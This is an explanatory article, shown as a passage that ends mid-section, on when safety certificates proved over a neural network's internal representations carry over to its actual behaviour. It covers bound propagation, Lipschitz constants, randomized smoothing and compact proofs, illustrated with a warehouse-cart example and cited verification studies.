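# Safety guarantees stated in a network's internal representations, and when they hold for its behaviour

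## What a guarantee about an internal representation says

A neural network computes its output in stages, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists between input and output are the network's internal representations. A safety proof can be about inputs and outputs, for example that no small change to a photograph of a stop sign changes the predicted class. It can also be about a representation, for example that the last layer labels every internal vector in some region "harmful". Proofs about representations are often much easier to find. But users and regulators care about behaviour, such as the text a model writes or where a robot ends up, and a proof about a representation supports a conclusion about behaviour only under further conditions.

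In symbols, an encoder E takes an input or a physical state x and computes a representation z = E(x), which the literature also calls a latent. Everything that happens afterwards is the downstream computation:

x → E → z → downstream computation → behaviour

In a language model, x is the prompt and z is the set of vectors at some layer. The downstream computation is the later layers and decoding, which picks each next word from the model's probabilities. In a robot, x is the physical state, and the downstream computation is the controller that turns z into a motor command and the machine that carries it out.

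Suppose, for example, that a warehouse cart drives toward a wall one metre from its starting point. Its front edge is at position p, and its load sticks out ahead of that edge by an overhang q of at most 0.2 m. An encoder turns the camera picture into the position alone, so z = p. The controller receives z and moves the cart forward by a distance d of at most 0.1 m, after which the camera takes a new picture. The clearance between load and wall after the move is h = 1 − p − q − d, and if h is negative, the load has hit the wall. The designer cannot compute h from z, because z does not include the overhang, and therefore uses the latent safety score φ(z) = 0.7 − z, which assumes the longest overhang and move.

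### Why people certify at the representation

A verifier is a program that proves or refutes a property of a network. For an image classifier, it starts from one photograph and considers every picture whose pixels differ from it by at most a small amount ε. Each of these is a valid picture, and most look the same to a person. Text has no such neighbourhoods. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. The user can word the question in nearly unlimited ways, and no distance between strings of letters groups those wordings together. Checking every text is also infeasible. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives the number of possible texts as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length, and a verifier that can only query the model must, in the worst case, try them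 all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and texts of 20 tokens, that is about 10^94 queries.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) study guardrail classifiers, the filters that screen a language model's traffic for harmful content. They define their regions in the classifier's internal representations because texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together there. They verify only the last step of the classifier.

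Depth is a further obstacle, because verifiers replace operations that are hard to analyse with simpler bounds, and the slack in those bounds builds up from layer to layer. Modern language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to pass information between token positions. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) names two operations in attention that make verification difficult. One is the softmax function, which turns scores into weights that sum to one, so every weight depends on every score. The other is the multiplication of quantities that both vary with the input. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the tightest softmax bound possible given separate limits on each score. In a synthetic test, verification with this bound certified 18% of cases with 4 tokens, under 1% with 16, and none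 with 32. It did much better on a trained classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones, where it certified 92.5% of the correctly classified examples with 49 tokens, compared with 46.5% for a standard method.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of an annual competition for verifiers. It includes a transformer benchmark whose two networks have two and three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, whereas language models in use have billions. The benchmark's organisers kept the networks shallow and narrow because larger ones are so hard to verify.

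For images, the obstacle is the size of the space to be searched. The same competition does include an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, but the properties to be verified concern only tiny changes around one given picture. A robot needs a property that holds in every situation it may reach. The competition's benchmark of that kind, which covers entire state spaces, has states of two to six numbers, and no verifier can search the space of all camera images in this way. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, propose compressing the state first and doing the computationally demanding verification in the smaller space. They add that a formal guarantee about the compressed model is by itself "not immediately useful", since the real system is a different one.

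Some safety requirements are also hard to express as a formula in physical terms. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) mention a robot that must not spill a container's contents. With a learned representation, engineers can train a score for "about to spill" from examples.

### Certificates and their common forms

A certificate is a proved statement about a set of representations or inputs. A worst-case certificate holds for every member of the set. For the cart, one such certificate is that φ(z) is at least 0.1 for every z between 0 and 0.6. Because φ falls as z grows, checking z = 0.6 is enough to prove this.

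The method of Kezins and colleagues is the same argument in thousands of dimensions. The last step of their classifier takes a weighted sum of the last hidden vector, with weights w and a constant b, and squeezes it into a number between 0 and 1 with an increasing function. They enclose the vectors of known harmful prompts in a box whose i-th side runs from l_i to u_i. The smallest weighted sum anywhere in the box is

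Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold for "harmful", the classifier flags every point in the box. That score occurs at a corner, so checking that one corner covers the infinitely many vectors in the box without approximation.

A probabilistic certificate holds with a stated probability, so its meaning depends on what that probability measures. Kezins and colleagues also fit bell-shaped distributions to the harmful vectors and compute how much of the fitted distribution falls on the correct side of the threshold. For a classifier built on GPT-2, an older language model, they find that 90% of it does. That figure applies to the harmful prompts people actually send only if the fitted distribution describes those prompts well.

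Conformal calibration gives a different kind of probability. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) applies it to a filter that scores each action a robot proposes and refuses those with high scores. Suppose the engineers hold back 19 unsafe actions and set the threshold at the lowest score among them. A new unsafe action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the filter has at most a 1 in 20 chance of letting it through. This bound holds for any scoring method, though a poor one makes the filter refuse many safe actions. The probability is taken over the draw of the 19 actions as well as the new one, so a filter calibrated on an unlucky set can let through more than 1 in 20 unsafe actions. Finally, some verifiers are themselves random. Casadio and colleagues put their typical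 chance of a wrong answer at 0.01%, and this uncertainty comes from the proof procedure rather than the inputs.

Certificates about representations usually take one of three forms. The first is a robustness radius, a distance within which the verdict cannot change. It is often calculated from a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a map can stretch the distance between two points. If a score equals s at some point and its Lipschitz constant is L, the score stays non-negative at every point closer than s/L. The cart's score changes by exactly as much as z does, so L = 1. At z = 0.5, φ is 0.2, so the radius is 0.2 m.

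A safe-set guarantee covers a whole region, such as the interval from 0 to 0.6 or the box around the harmful prompts, and needs no central point. A guarantee that information is absent means that nobody can extract it from z. The best-known version is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can read a given concept from the representation better than a constant guess. If long and short loads occur equally often at every position, the cart's z is linearly guarded for the overhang. Such a guarantee is desirable when the concept is a person's gender and the aim is fair treatment, but it is a warning for the cart, because the missing overhang determines whether the load hits the wall.

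### From latent score to true safety

In practice φ is often a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as toxicity, from a representation. Nothing in the training makes a probe's verdict a fact about behaviour. Transfer is the step from a certificate about representations to a true statement about behaviour. Mootz and colleagues give a condition for it in their study of latent safety filters, where h measures the true safety of a state and is non-negative exactly when the state is safe:

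φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x that the system can reach

The latent score φ(E(x)) may be lower than the true score h(x), but never higher. If φ(E(x)) ≥ 0, then h(x) ≥ φ(E(x)) ≥ 0, so x is truly safe. For the cart, h = 1 − p − q − d is smallest at q = 0.2 and d = 0.1, where it equals 0.7 − p, which is φ(z). The inequality therefore holds, so a non-negative latent score rules out a collision on the next move.

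Lutkus and colleagues express the same idea with sets. They pass all unsafe states through the encoder and define the latent safe set as the representations to which no unsafe state maps. For the cart, this set is the positions up to 0.7 m. Some safe states fall outside it. A cart at 0.75 m with no overhang would keep at least 0.15 m of clearance, but it has the same representation as a cart with a full overhang, so the method must exclude it. Excluding safe states reduces performance but leaves the guarantee intact.

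A yes-or-no guarantee needs only that φ is negative wherever h is negative. The inequality is slightly stronger and also gives a lower bound on clearance. A latent score of 0.1 means at least 0.1 m of clearance, so an engineer can work out how much error the system tolerates.

### Complete cuts and partial views

A representation is a complete cut if all of the input's influence on the output passes through it, and a partial view if some of that influence bypasses it.

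A transformer keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to these vectors. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the residual streams of all positions at any one layer determine the probabilities for the next token. Each layer computes only from those vectors and fixed weights, so the vectors at one layer determine all later ones and form a complete cut for the next token. They also patched residual streams across tasks at every layer of six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, and found zero divergence between the patched and original output distributions.

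The vector at a single position does not determine the output while attention layers remain. In attention, the update at position p is a weighted sum over every position j up to p, Σ α_pj V_j, where V_j is computed from the residual stream at j and α_pj is the attention weight. An instruction early in the prompt can therefore affect the output through its own position, even while the vector at the current position is well inside a certified region. After the last layer no attention remains, and the vector at the final position alone determines the next token's probabilities. Kezins and colleagues certify at such a point, so their z fully determines the classifier's verdict. The text of the language model that the classifier guards does not depend on z, because that model computes its text separately.

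The cart shows that the same z can be complete for one output and partial for another. The controller receives only z, so z is a complete cut for the motor command. It is a partial view of the collision, because the overhang changes the clearance without passing through z. The guarantee still transfers because φ already subtracts the most clearance the overhang can take away. A partial view can therefore be enough if the effects that bypass z can be bounded. A complete cut ensures only that z contains everything relevant to the output, and a badly trained φ can still give the wrong value for z.

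### The four conditions

A certificate about z also holds for the network's behaviour when four conditions are met: coverage, a latent label that matches real safety, an account of the downstream computation, and validity over time. Any of these conditions can fail even when the certificate is true.

Coverage means that the inputs that matter have representations inside the certified region. Suppose a worker parks the cart at 0.85 m. With a full overhang and a full move, the load ends up 0.15 m past the wall's surface, but the certificate covers only positions from 0 to 0.6 m, so it does not apply. Comparing the position with that range is enough to reveal the gap. Gaps are harder to see with language because many vectors in a region may not correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues report that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region map back to valid sentences.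 Kezins and colleagues built their regions from toxic prompts, and they state that kinds of harm absent from that collection, such as help with weapons or self-harm, receive no certificate.

The label fails when φ no longer represents what people care about. Suppose someone loads a ladder that overhangs by 0.5 m. At 0.6 m the encoder returns the correct position and the latent score is still 0.1, but the clearance after a full move is −0.2 m. Every component works as specified, but the assumption about overhangs in φ is wrong. More generally, an encoder can give unsafe states the same representation as safe ones, even when the learned model shows no error. In a simulated system by Mootz and colleagues, the latent model is exact and the latent score stays at 0.5, but the true safety value drops below zero for some settings.

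An account of the downstream computation proves, or at least bounds, what the later stages do with z. Suppose the overhang is 0.2 m again, but a new docking routine works from the raw camera picture, bypassing z, and pushes the cart 0.2 m further. At 0.6 m the latent score is still 0.1, but the clearance is now −0.1 m, because z no longer fully determines the motor command and φ is unchanged. Even without a bypass, later stages can amplify small errors. If the path from z to the length of the move has a Lipschitz constant of 10, an error of 0.05 m in z permits a change of 0.5 m in the move. With 0.1 m of clearance, that bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but too loose to rule out a collision.

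Language models have many layers between z and the text, and those layers can compensate for a change that an engineer makes at z. *BarrierSteer* (2026) steers a model's hidden states toward a learned safe set. It disclaims a worst-case guarantee, partly because the learned classifier can label a hidden state safe while the later layers and decoding still produce unsafe text. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) reports experiments with prompts that imitate a steering vector, a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Matching the target activations was a useful proxy for the behaviour but did not always produce it.

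Validity over time is the condition a one-off check most easily misses. Suppose the cart has no docking routine, starts at 0.6 m with a full overhang, and moves 0.1 m each time. The first move is safe, as certified, but it takes the cart to 0.7 m, outside the certified interval. The second move brings the load into contact with the wall, and the third drives it 0.1 m past that point.

Probabilistic certificates similarly weaken over multiple steps. The conformal guarantee for robot filters bounds the risk of a single step. If that bound is 5% at every step, the summed bound reaches 100% after 20 steps and no longer rules anything out. In a transformer, a complete cut at a middle layer is complete only for the next token. The token after that passes through the lower layers again, where it attends to lower-layer vectors from earlier positions, and the middle layer does not generally preserve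 those vectors.

Control theory's answer is the barrier function. This is a function φ that is non-negative on a safe set and whose rate of change obeys

dφ/dt ≥ −α φ

for some positive constant α. Deep inside the safe set φ is large and may fall quickly. As φ approaches zero the permitted rate of decline shrinks with it, and at the boundary φ may not fall at all, so the system cannot leave. For a system that moves in steps, the change in φ over one step takes the place of the rate, with α at most 1. The cart's φ becomes a barrier function if the controller respects this rule. With α = 0.5, each move may use up at most half of the current score: 0.05 m from a position of 0.6 m, then 0.025 m, and so on. The cart creeps toward 0.7 m and never passes it.

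This reasoning assumes that the latent model correctly describes how z moves. Lutkus and colleagues show that if the true motion of z differs from the modelled motion by at most γ, and φ has Lipschitz constant L, the score can fall below zero, but no lower than −Lγ/α. If the cart's wheels slip by up to 0.01 m per move, still within the 0.1 m limit, then Lγ/α is 1 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 m, and the cart may reach 0.72 m, just outside the latent safe set. A designer who expects the slip can use φ(z) = 0.68 − z from the start to keep the cart at or below 0.7 m.

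## Carrying a bound from a hidden layer through to the output

A certificate about a representation transfers to the output when one proof covers both halves of the computation. The encoder half shows that every input of interest has its representation in some region Z, and the downstream half shows that every representation in Z leads to an acceptable output. If z is a complete cut, every input of interest therefore leads to an acceptable output. For a classifier that handles one input at a time, this argument meets all four conditions. The encoder half provides coverage, and the downstream half accounts for the later layers. The property concerns the output, so it needs no latent label, and nothing has to hold over time. The hard part is making Z small enough that the downstream half can be proved.

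### Propagating boxes and lines

Interval bound propagation tracks the lowest and highest value that each number in a network can take. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.8)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

Suppose the network accepts an input when y is positive, and the verifier must cover every x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and every x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3. Within this input box, x₁ − x₂ runs from 0.1 to 0.5, so h₁ does too. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.8 runs from −0.3 to 0.1. Negative values become zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. These ranges form a box at the hidden layer, which serves as Z. The output y is then at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1 and at most 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, so the network accepts every input in the input box.

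The method is sound because each step keeps every value that can occur, though a step may also add values that cannot. Here the true minimum of y is 0.2, but the method gives a lower bound of 0.1 because it combines h₁ = 0.1, which requires x₁ = 0.4, with h₂ = 0.1, which requires x₁ = 0.6. This over-approximation can stop a verifier from proving a true property, but it never lets the verifier prove a false one.

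The overestimate can be much larger. Suppose two hidden units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1. Their difference is always 0, but the box only restricts each unit to [0, 1], so the bound on the difference is [−1, 1]. The next layer starts from that inflated range and may inflate it again.

Linear bound propagation avoids this by describing each unit with formulas in the inputs. Both units become x, and x − x is exactly 0. A unit that switches between zero and a positive value has no exact linear formula, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. In the small network, write a = x₁ + x₂ − 0.8. Between a = −0.3 and a = 0.1, h₂ never exceeds the line 0.25a + 0.075. The other unit never switches, so h₁ = x₁ − x₂. Substituting both gives

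y ≥ 2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.25a − 0.075 = 1.75x₁ − 2.25x₂ + 0.125

The smallest value of the right-hand side in the input box is 0.15, halfway between the box bound and the true minimum. Splitting the problem by the sign of a closes the rest of the gap. Where a is negative, h₂ is 0 and y is at least 0.2. Where a is positive, y equals x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.8, which is at least 0.3. The minimum is therefore 0.2. But each unit that can switch may double the number of cases, so 50 such units can produce up to 2⁵⁰ cases.

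Current verifiers combine these techniques. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds on graphics processors and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. The largest network the tools attempted in that edition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its size does not show how many properties they proved, because a tool can attempt a network, run out of time and score nothing. Fewer than half of the teams voted to include this classifier, which put it in the competition's extended track.

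Parameter count is also a poor measure of difficulty. The same competition's regular track included image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but the verifier had to search over only five inputs: a distance and four noise values. The transformer benchmark's two networks have at most 76,000 parameters but take 3,072 inputs per picture. They use a simpler component in place of standard layer normalisation, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Each pixel value may change by at most one step out of 255. The sentence-classification benchmark starts from 30 numbers per sentence, so the proof does not cover whatever turns text into those numbers.

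### Multiplying stretch factors

Lipschitz constants make the calculation much shorter, because they can be multiplied together. Suppose an attacker can shift an input by a distance of 0.1 and the encoder's constant is 2. The representation then moves by at most 0.2. If the downstream constant is 3, the logits (the scores from which a classifier picks its answer) move by at most 0.6.

The answer changes only if another class overtakes the leading one, so we need to bound the difference between their logits. A move of length 0.6 reduces that difference most when it lowers the leading logit and raises the other by the same amount. Each logit then changes by 0.6/√2, about 0.42, so the difference shrinks by √2 × 0.6, about 0.85. If the leading class is ahead by 1, it stays ahead.

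Now suppose the downstream constant is still 3, but the smallest upper bound anyone can prove for it is 10. The calculation then gives a limit of 2 on how far the logits can move and about 2.8 on how much their difference can change. These limits are too loose to be useful, even though the network is as robust as before.

Loose constants are common because the standard estimate multiplies the constants of all the layers. For an encoder made of n linear steps T₁ to Tₙ, Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), in *REaaS*, use the bound

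‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ ≤ ‖T₁‖ × ‖T₂‖ × … × ‖Tₙ‖ × ‖δ‖

where δ is the change to the input and ‖Tⱼ‖ is the largest factor by which step j can stretch a vector. The product assumes that each step stretches most in exactly the direction that the previous step stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles a vector's width and halves its height, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

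*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026) shows that a bound on how far a network's output can move does not guarantee that its answer stays the same. The paper studies decoders that use electrical recordings from the scalp to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. One of them is EEGNet, a neural network with 2,484 parameters. Bindra multiplied bounds on its layers to obtain a constant L, then tested whether a shift of size ε in the recording moved the output by at most Lε. The bound held for all nine people at every ε tested. Yet at ε = 0.25, an attack that searched for the most damaging shift cut accuracy from 59.4% to 33.7% (guessing would give 25%).

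A valid certificate is compatible with a failed task, because the check has to pass whenever L is a valid Lipschitz constant, however badly the network performs. An overestimate of L makes the check easier to pass. Bindra also applied a test that does concern the network's answer, which counts a correctly classified recording as safe only if its margin exceeds √2 × Lε. This is the calculation above, with L in place of 2 × 3. No recording passed this test at any ε above zero. The study therefore had a valid certificate for one property, but none for the property that users need.

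The margin test was also very loose. At ε = 0.05 the attack reduced accuracy by only 5.7 percentage points, so most of the correct answers withstood it, but the test certified none of them. A bound can evidently be vacuous even for a small network. Bindra also attacked two older kinds of decoder, which lost 33.5 and 24.4 points at ε = 0.25. Neither had a Lipschitz certificate, so these results show that the decoders are fragile but are not further cases of a certificate holding while the task fails.

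Engineers can instead keep the constant small during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) does this for language models by limiting the weights at every step. A model with 145 million parameters and a proven constant below 10 predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly, while an ordinary model reached 39.4%. The constrained model matched that accuracy only when the bound was allowed to rise to 10²⁶⁴. With a bound that large, a logit margin of 1 is guaranteed to hold only for shifts smaller than about 10⁻²⁶⁴.

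Scale alone does not explain this failure. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certification to vision models with billions of parameters and finds that results keep improving with size. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without stretching them, and the Lipschitz constants do not build up from layer to layer. The models replace attention, which has no straightforward Lipschitz control, with an operation that moves information across the image by shifting features between positions. A designer can therefore certify very large networks by choosing an architecture that suits the proof, but this does not help someone who has to certify an existing language model built on attention.

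### Certifying an encoder for later use

Developers often reuse one pretrained encoder and train a small classifier on top of it for each new task. If the encoder already has a certificate, only the new classifier needs a proof.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove a condition for the simplest such classifier, a single linear layer. It has one weight vector Wⱼ for each class j, and the logit fⱼ is the weighted sum Wⱼ · z. The predicted class y survives every permitted change δ to the input if

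‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ ≤ (f_y − fⱼ) / ‖W_y − Wⱼ‖ for every other class j

The left side is the distance the representation moves, and the right side is the distance it can move before class j's score reaches the predicted class's score. The condition is tighter than the √2 calculation because it uses the exact difference between two weight vectors instead of one constant for the whole layer.

A second theorem concerns the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It applies to any bounded loss with Lipschitz constant C. With probability at least 1 − ρ over the choice of n test inputs, an attack raises the expected loss by no more than

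K × C × (average largest movement of the representation) + B√(log(2/ρ) / 2n)

K measures the size of the final layer's weights, and B is the largest possible loss. The last term accounts for testing only n inputs, and it shrinks as n grows. For one encoder and task, the increase in loss divided by K and C was 0.08. The average movement that bounds it was 0.98, so the theorem held, with a bound about 12 times the measured value.

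To test the condition for single predictions, Nern and colleagues took encoders that other researchers had trained to resist attacks, froze them, and fitted linear layers for new image collections:

| Encoder's training images | New task | Correct | Correct under attack | Meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
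| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, as the theorem predicts, but many robust images did not meet it. The percentages in the last column are estimates rather than proofs, because Nern and colleagues estimated how far each representation could move by attacking the encoder, and an attack can miss the worst case.

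The ImageNet encoder's robustness on its training images did not carry over to CIFAR-10. Under attack, its representations moved by 1.27 on average for ImageNet pictures and by 15.7 for CIFAR-10 pictures, which are much smaller and had to be enlarged. The theorem also assumes that the encoder stays fixed. Retraining the whole CIFAR-100 network for CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy to 94.2% but lowered accuracy under attack to 3.9%.

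*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) examines when an encoder's robustness carries over to a classifier built on it, using a mathematical model in which each input is a mixture of a few underlying features. After ordinary pretraining, the classifier can be fragile. If adversarial pretraining yields hidden units that each respond to a single feature, the classifier inherits the encoder's robustness. This theorem applies to idealised data and doesn't give a robustness radius for a real image.

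Qu and colleagues supply the proof for the encoder that Nern and colleagues replaced with an attack. In their setting a company runs the encoder as an online service, and a client who cannot see its weights trains a classifier on the representations it returns. The client first proves that the classifier's answer stays the same while the representation moves by less than some distance R_F. The service then looks for the largest radius R such that

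‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ < R_F for every δ shorter than R

The method tries a value of R, uses linear bound propagation to find a range for each number in the representation, and combines these ranges into an upper limit on the representation's total movement. If the limit is below R_F, then R is a valid radius for the original picture, and the method tries a larger value. Otherwise, it tries a smaller one.

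The radii depend heavily on how the company trained the encoder. When Qu and colleagues penalized the product of the layers' stretch factors during training, the average certified radius on photographs of house numbers was 0.275, compared with 0.011 for an encoder with standard training and 0.014 for one trained to resist attacks. A shift of 0.275 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in one of these pictures changes each by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or slightly more than one brightness step out of 255.

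The client could also have certified the encoder and classifier together by sending 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to the service. The two-part method needed two queries and cut the server's time per picture from about 73 seconds to one. It also gave a larger radius on the house numbers, 0.275 compared with 0.226. However, the one-part method used an encoder without the penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the proof.

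### Smoothing the encoder

Certification with noisy copies goes by the name of randomized smoothing. It replaces a classifier with a majority vote over its answers to many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added. A small shift of the input moves the centre of the noise only slightly, and most of the noisy copies that could arise before the shift can still arise after it. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives a certain answer with probability p. After a shift of size ε, that probability is at least

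Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the result is about 0.78, so the answer keeps its majority. The argument uses only the noise, so it works for a network of any size or design. In return, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original one, every prediction requires many runs, and the estimate of p from a finite sample has a small chance of being wrong.

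Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, smooth both halves of the computation and combine the results. They aim for individual fairness, which requires a model to give similar people the same decision. For photographs of faces, they define similarity with a generative model, a network that converts pictures into codes and back. The difference between the average code of pale faces and the average code of other faces gives a direction a in the space of codes. Moving a code c along this direction changes the skin tone. The people similar to a given person then correspond to the line segment c + t·a, with t between −ε and ε.

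An encoder turns these codes into representations. Smoothing the encoder gives a centre r and a distance d₁ such that the representations of the entire segment lie within d₁ of r. Smoothing the classifier gives a distance d₂ around r within which the decision cannot change. If d₁ < d₂, everyone on the segment receives the same decision. The failure probabilities add up, so if each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 99.8%.

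Peychev and colleagues tested a classifier that detects smiles on 312 photographs of celebrities, with skin tone as the sensitive attribute. With standard training, they could certify 0.6% of the photographs. Training the encoder to place similar people close together raised this to 98.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.9%. When skin tone, age and hair colour varied together, the same training raised the certified share from zero to 86.5%. When they trained the encoder without knowing its later use, they still certified between 80% and 96% of the photographs on seven new tasks. All these results depend on the generative model. If two people look alike to a human but the line segment does not connect them, the certificate does not apply to that pair.

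The most general recent version is that of Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*. They certify encoders such as CLIP, which places pictures and captions in one shared space, and they measure change by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Their smoothed encoder averages the representations of many noisy copies of a picture. Let S be the average similarity between the noisy and the clean representations, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After an attack of size ε, the similarity between the smoothed representation and the clean one is at least

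2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

With S = 0.95, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, the bound is about 0.75. Ordinary encoders have low scores because noise disturbs their representations. Xia and colleagues therefore put a noise-removing network in front of the encoder and a small correcting network behind it, leaving the encoder unchanged. For CLIP with σ = 0.5, the similarity then stayed above 0.5 within an average radius of 0.455, up from 0.101.

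Whether a similarity of 0.5 or 0.75 is enough depends on the downstream task. Suppose a program picks the caption closest to a picture. Xia and colleagues prove that the choice between the best caption and a rival survives if the similarity stays above

√(1 − m² / (2(1 − ρ)))

where m is the best caption's lead over the rival and ρ is the similarity between the two captions. If the lead is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.995. A certified similarity of 0.75 would then say nothing about which caption the program picks. The radius for the retrieval task uses this stricter threshold, so it can be far smaller than the radius for the representation.

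The certificates also guarantee much less robustness than the encoder appears to have under attack. With CLIP at ε = 0.75, under 1% of the pictures kept a certified similarity above 0.5. In a separate test at ε = 2, the similarity stayed at 0.5 or above for 98% of pictures under the strongest attack Xia and colleagues tried. The true robustness lies between these results, since a proof can understate it and an attack can miss the worst case.

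Xia and colleagues also placed their smoothed encoders in multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures. This improved performance under attack in experiments, but the theorem does not guarantee the improvement, because it covers only predictions that are vectors compared by cosine similarity. In a multimodal model, the picture's representation only partly determines the answer, which also depends on the text of the question. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds that certification suits individual perception components. It remains difficult to certify how a model combines picture and text, generates an answer word by word, or follows instructions.

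### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

The methods so far don't require knowing how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) start from that knowledge, which they get through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

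Inspecting the weights revealed a simple algorithm. The model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one and copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the largest number dominates. The order of the numbers has little effect.

Checking all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, proves the exact accuracy but requires about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues used the algorithm to shorten the proof. Attention produces a weighted average, so a mixture of numbers cannot push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst number in the mixture would. If the model is correct on a set of simple sequences containing at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the sequences that mix them, so the verifier needs to check only the simple ones.

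Still shorter proofs group together all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst about them. They can also replace a large matrix with a simple approximation and assume that whatever it leaves out does the greatest possible harm. The table gives the average result for five of the 102 proof strategies:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
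| Check only simple sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the direct path from input to output, without further corrections | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The correction in the fourth row addresses the same problem that arose with the two hidden units that both equal x. When two terms depend on the same variable, bounding them separately allows that variable to take a different value in each term. Gross and colleagues move the average of one term into the other before bounding them, which doubles the accuracy they can prove with almost no extra computation.

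Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, but the quality of the explanation also affected how tight the bounds were. Under one approximation, attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. In models where this approximation was more accurate, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since an inaccurate or needlessly complicated explanation produces a weaker bound or a longer proof.

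These proofs cover every input, whereas a robustness radius covers only the inputs near a single one. However, the proofs bound average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. A bound of 95.3% allows errors on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences, so it would not rule out a rare but dangerous mistake.

The main obstacle to proving such bounds for larger models is the build-up of small errors that have no known pattern. The matrix that governs attention in these transformers is a product of several smaller ones. Approximating the product directly left only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated the factors separately and assumed that their errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. In the real network the errors mostly don't reinforce one another, but they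 found no way to prove this without multiplying out the matrices. They suspect that such behaviour often has no short explanation, and they suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of what typically happens.

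## Which real inputs a certified region covers

Bound propagation starts from a set of inputs, so the region it produces at a hidden layer contains the representation of each one. For text and camera images, designers often have no usable set of inputs to start from, so they define a region directly in the latent space, usually around the representations of known examples. They then have to find out which real inputs the region covers.

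### Silence and false alarms

A latent region can leave out the representations of some inputs of concern, and it can also contain points that don't represent any input.

Suppose an encoder places every harmful prompt on the quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a classifier flags a prompt when z₁ + z₂ exceeds 0.9. This sum is at least 1 everywhere on the quarter circle, so the classifier catches every harmful prompt. The smallest box around the quarter circle is the square from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A verifier that checks the whole square reports a failure, because the sum is 0 at the corner (0, 0). This is a false alarm, since no harmful prompt has that representation.

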